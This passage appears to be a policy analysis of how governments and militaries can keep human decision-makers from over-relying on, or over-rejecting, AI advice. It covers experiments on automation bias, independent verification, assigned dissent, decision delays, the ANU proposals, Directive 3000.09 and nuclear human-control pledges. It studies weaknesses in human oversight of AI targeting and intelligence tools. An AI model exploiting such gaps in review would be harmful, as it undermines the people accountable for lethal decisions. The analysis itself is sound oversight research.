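Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three procedures with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these people followed wrong advice less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Unlike them, a minister who finds such a procedure annoying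 can tell staff to drop it.

Writing down a first answer takes a few minutes. A bigger drawback is that people may defend an answer once they have committed to it, especially in front of colleagues. In Ming's small forecasting experiment, the people who used a model to check their own guess did worst. Keeping the first answer private and provisional is probably better, though officials may still dislike having a record that they were wrong.

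### Showing sources and confidence

A system can show a source and a probability beside each claim, much as US intelligence rules require human analysts to do. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had people predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. When participants could see the model's confidence, they followed it more often when that confidence was high and less often when it was low. Their final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because they had too little information that the model lacked. An official who doubts a weakly supported claim still needs another way to find out whether it is true.

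The displayed confidence also has to be calibrated. Checking this takes a large set of past answers with known outcomes, which few ministries have.

### Why explanations can make over-reliance worse

Explaining an AI's reasoning, which might be expected to help people spot flaws, can instead increase over-reliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Their tasks included judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions.

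Explanations may fail to prevent over-reliance partly because people judge whether an explanation is plausible, which is much easier than judging whether it is true. A model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. People may also assume a model is competent just because it gives an explanation, or get tired of reading and accept the conclusion.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an AI's answer quicker to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. In hard mazes, people over-relied on the AI less when an explanation made its answer easy to verify. By the same logic, a highlighted detail on a satellite photograph should help an analyst more than a three-paragraph explanation of why a foreign leader is bluffing.

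### Training on known failures

Some training shows people real mistakes that the system has made, so that they learn when to expect them. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors (following a wrong recommendation) but not omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag), probably because a missing alert gives trainees nothing to question.

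Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, studied only 24 people in a simulated control room and let some of them experience an automated aid's failures during training. These trainees later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although some over-reliance remained.

Two minutes of calibration training improved officials' estimates, but this training teaches them about their own overconfidence, not about a particular system's faults. Training on those faults takes longer and goes out of date whenever a supplier replaces the model.

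### Checking independently before acting

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship once they knew the report was wrong, although outsiders don't know exactly how the error was discovered. An agency could require an independent check before any operation that relies on AI, so that finding such an error doesn't depend on luck. But adding a second person is not enough. In the same experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed events and followed wrong directives as often as people working alone. Both crew members had the same aid and the same instruments. A useful check therefore needs different evidence, such as a new photograph or a source the software did not use.

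Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. If there are three stages and each review takes ten minutes, a list of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours to review, which would occupy about 21 people around the clock for a day. Maven became famous for the efficiency of a targeting cell with roughly that many people in total. A commander who adopts the rule must find more staff or strike fewer targets a day.

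### Assigned dissent

A leader can also order someone to argue against the AI's recommendation. Objecting then becomes part of that person's job, which could be useful in hierarchies. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers played through a nuclear crisis. Participants noted that rank can silence dissent, and confident speakers often shaped decisions more than the data did.

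However, people can tell when an objector is acting a part. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that sincere disagreement stimulated better thinking in groups than role-played disagreement. Finding an official who already doubts the recommendation, and protecting that person's career, may therefore help more than assigning someone to object.

Dissenters can also be wrong. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B challenged the CIA's assessments of Soviet military power. The CIA revised its estimates, but several of Team B's more alarming claims later proved exaggerated. A leader may also set up a rival team to get the answer the first one refused to give. Critics said this was the purpose of the Pentagon office that produced alternative intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

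US intelligence researchers are developing software to do some of this work through a programme called REASON. The software is meant to suggest evidence that analysts have overlooked in their draft reports and point out weak arguments. It should cost less than a team of people, but it will miss errors that it shares with the model used for the draft.

### A minimum time before acting

A rule could require decision-makers to wait a set number of hours before acting on an AI's advice, unless a senior person records why waiting is too dangerous. This suits cases in which a reversible step can keep the situation from getting worse in the meantime. For example, a navy can shadow a suspicious ship overnight and board it in the morning, and a finance ministry can delay an announcement until officials have recalculated a forecast.

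The waiting condition in the meal experiment comes closest to testing this idea, but the wait lasted seconds, not hours. Staff might use the extra time to collect more support for what they already believe, unless the rule specifies what they must check. If the warning is right, the delay is harmful because it gives the other side the same extra hours.

### Less trust in bad advice, and in good advice too

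Most of these measures aim to make people more sceptical, but decisions can get worse if people become equally sceptical of good and bad advice. Suppose an official and an AI disagree on 100 questions, and the AI is right on 75 of them. If training lowers the official's acceptance of both good and bad advice by 20 percentage points, the official will reject 15 more correct answers and 5 more incorrect ones.

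| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed, out of 75 | 60 | 45 |
| Bad advice followed, out of 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 60 |

The official now makes ten more mistakes in total, even though over-reliance has fallen by a third. An agency that counted only commission errors would miss the increase and call the training a success. A uniform drop in acceptance reduces mistakes only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where it and the official disagree.

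Training on failures carries a particular risk of making people rely on AI too little. Participants in the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues were less willing to rely on a superior model after seeing it make mistakes, and a course built around an AI's worst errors exposes people to the same kind of evidence. Including examples of the system being right when people were wrong, in realistic proportions, might reduce the effect.

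The same person can also show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. In the workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe, participants embraced the AI when it agreed with them and dismissed it when it didn't. Each group played the crisis three times, first in ordinary conditions, then with deepfakes and cyberattacks, and finally with warnings, given before the group discussed its choice, about where bias might enter. Because the warnings always came last, the design can't separate their effect from that of two rounds of practice. A general warning about trusting machines would be of little use to participants like these, who needed to be more sceptical of advice they agreed with and more open to advice they didn't.

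Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing adjustments can therefore reduce aversion to algorithms, but it may also increase over-reliance, because a person who feels in control of a forecast may accept a bad one more readily.

### The Australian National University's proposals

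These measures mostly concern individual users. A project at the Australian National University, which ran from 2022 to 2025 and was funded by Australia's defence department, considered how a whole government decides to go to war. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects the project's recommendations.

Several proposals concern who takes part in the decision. Jenny Davis, a sociologist, wants "experts in the loop", meaning high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists with basic training in AI. She thinks technicians who understand the software but not the adversary can't do this job. Governments would also have to keep training and assessing these experts in their own subjects, so that they don't lose that expertise.

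Mitja Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body of lawyers, engineers, ethicists, decision-makers and people from civil society to advise on the use of force. It would help assign people responsibility for decisions that AI has influenced. It could also question assumptions that officials share, but deliberations about war are secret and sometimes last only hours, so its members would need security clearances and a place in the process before a crisis began.

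Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Sienknecht want integrators, the people who fit a finished product into an organisation, to be trained along with developers and users. Integrators help determine which alerts appear on which screens, but governments often overlook them.

Yee-Kuang Heng recommends that a unit in Australia's strategic assessment staff challenge AI-assisted intelligence, and that officials practise doing so before a crisis. Training people to be sceptical achieves little if they have no time to check the software's output. Toni Erskine, who led the project, and Davis warn against writing automation bias into procedure, for example by cutting the time for checks because the software is usually right.

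Neil Renic suggests that researchers run decision-makers through virtual-reality exercises at increasing speed to find the point at which they stop reasoning about a choice and merely approve it. The results would provide some evidence for setting a minimum decision time.

Erskine also worries that when a system returns one confident prediction, the contested legal and moral question of whether a war is permissible may seem settled. She recommends that developers avoid making systems seem human, and that leaders learn to regard the systems' outputs as guesses based on data. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, adds that governments should hesitate to use a system unless it is more accurate than people, and should be open about their reviews of its errors.

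The contributors differ about the dangers. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think AI could help leaders understand that an adversary is acting out of fear. Osonde Osoba favours programmes for responsible AI but describes a hypothetical case in which slow procedures delay a state's response and weaken its deterrent. For example, an adversary who knows about a compulsory 12-hour review might plan an attack that takes six hours.

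These are mostly arguments from theory and history, and the project did not test them in a working government. One of its few experiments, Paul Lushenko's survey at two US war colleges, found that human oversight was one factor in officers' trust in AI. If knowing that a safeguard exists increases trust, some officers may check the AI's output less.

### What governments already do

Some of these measures are in use, usually in a weaker form than their advocates want.

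| Measure | Known use |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Common in experiments, but no government is known to require it of leaders |
| Showing sources and confidence | US intelligence agencies require it of finished analysis |
| Training | The US ordered a national-security AI curriculum in June 2026 |
| Independent verification | US Central Command tightened its targeting checks after the Minab strike, partly by using more AI |
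| Assigned dissent | Britain's defence ministry has had an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge since 2022 |
| Minimum time | No public rule for AI-assisted advice |

The British office tests assumptions through wargames and teams that argue the other side. It is part of a wider effort to avoid repeating the groupthink that preceded the Iraq war, and was not designed for AI.

Safeguards also need staff to carry them out. US government auditors found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that oversees the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other tasks had taken priority, including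 writing guidance on generative AI.

### The weapons directive and the gap for advice

The main US policy on military autonomy covers weapons but not AI that advises decision-makers. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

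Software that ranks targets for a person to approve does not fire anything, so it falls outside the directive's requirements. The Pentagon's general AI principles apply, but they are far less detailed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to decision support. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement that uses AI-generated targets, lawyers to review the software as they would a weapon, and the software to keep readable records of how it reaches its recommendations.

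CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could subject maps, databases and chatbots to weapons reviews, and officials would have to decide where the chain begins.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no reliable report of a new version had appeared by early December. The memorandum's public text orders training on AI's limitations and common testing methods, but doesn't mention automation bias. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that it places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with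 outside regulators. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it also means that the commanders who want faster decisions judge whether those decisions are too fast.

### International texts

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closest to a rule on over-reliance. The United States launched it, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. One clause asks states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The US State Department describes military AI as including decision support for defence leaders, so the clause covers more than weapons. But the declaration is not legally binding, sets no standard for the training, and does not mention algorithm aversion.

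In UN talks on autonomous weapons, the negotiators' May 2025 working draft describes such a weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This definition excludes a system that recommends targets if an officer has to approve each strike, even if the officer approves every recommendation. In September 2025, 42 states told the UN expert group in a joint statement that the draft was good enough to begin negotiating on, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In a separate resolution in December 2024, the General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly, but it mainly asked for states' views.

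The Cove also compares national standards. The United States requires appropriate levels of human judgement, Britain "appropriate human oversight", and NATO appropriate levels of judgement and care. The word "appropriate" lets one policy cover both an air-defence crew with a minute to act and a planning staff with a month. It also makes a breach hard to prove, because these phrases do not specify how much time a person must have or what evidence they must see.

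### Nuclear pledges and what is in writing

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the pledge covers the warnings and assessments a leader receives before deciding. An early draft of the Political Declaration contained a similar clause, but the final version left it out.

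President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. Keating describes the agreement as denying AI the authority to launch such weapons. Under the agreement, a president could still decide to launch them on the basis of an AI assessment.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a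 broader but much vaguer phrase than the 2024 pledge.

US domestic rules have changed too. A framework issued under Biden barred agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's AI memorandum and its associated guidance, and the public text of the replacement doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The policy may be unchanged, since the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. Congress's defence act for 2025 still states that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, but that wording doesn't cover the advice behind the decision.

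### How much does a human in the loop protect?

All these pledges depend on a person who can recognise a bad recommendation. The main objection is that this person offers little protection if everything they know about the situation comes from the machine. Keating gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning computer reported American missile launches in 1983. Petrov judged that the alarm was false and did not report an attack, partly because he had other knowledge to check it against. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than the handful of missiles on his screen, and ground radar had not confirmed them.

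Defenders of current practice reply that a strike passes through many hands. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* points out that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review the strike and commanders make the final decision. Suppose that each of these three people catches half of all errors, independently of the others. Only 12.5% of errors then get through. But if 30% of errors lie in data that all three share and can't check, such as an old database entry, those all get through, and the total rises to about 39%:

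0.30 + 0.70 × 0.125 ≈ 0.39

Extra reviewers who see the same data would barely help, because the total can't fall below 30%.

Another proposed safeguard is for people to keep the judgements that machines are least fit to make. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* argues that AI should support but not replace decisions about military necessity, the rules of engagement and whether civilian harm would be proportionate. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general quoted by Task & Purpose, draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. These distinctions are sound. A commander can refuse a strike that would kill too many civilians, however the target was found, but that judgement depends on an estimate of how many civilians are there. If the system supplies that estimate and gets it wrong, the commander can approve an unlawful strike in good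 faith.

Human approval is still useful. People stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, and a fully automatic process would have had nobody to stop it. The objection is a reason to give the approving officer evidence that the system did not select, time to examine it and authority to refuse.
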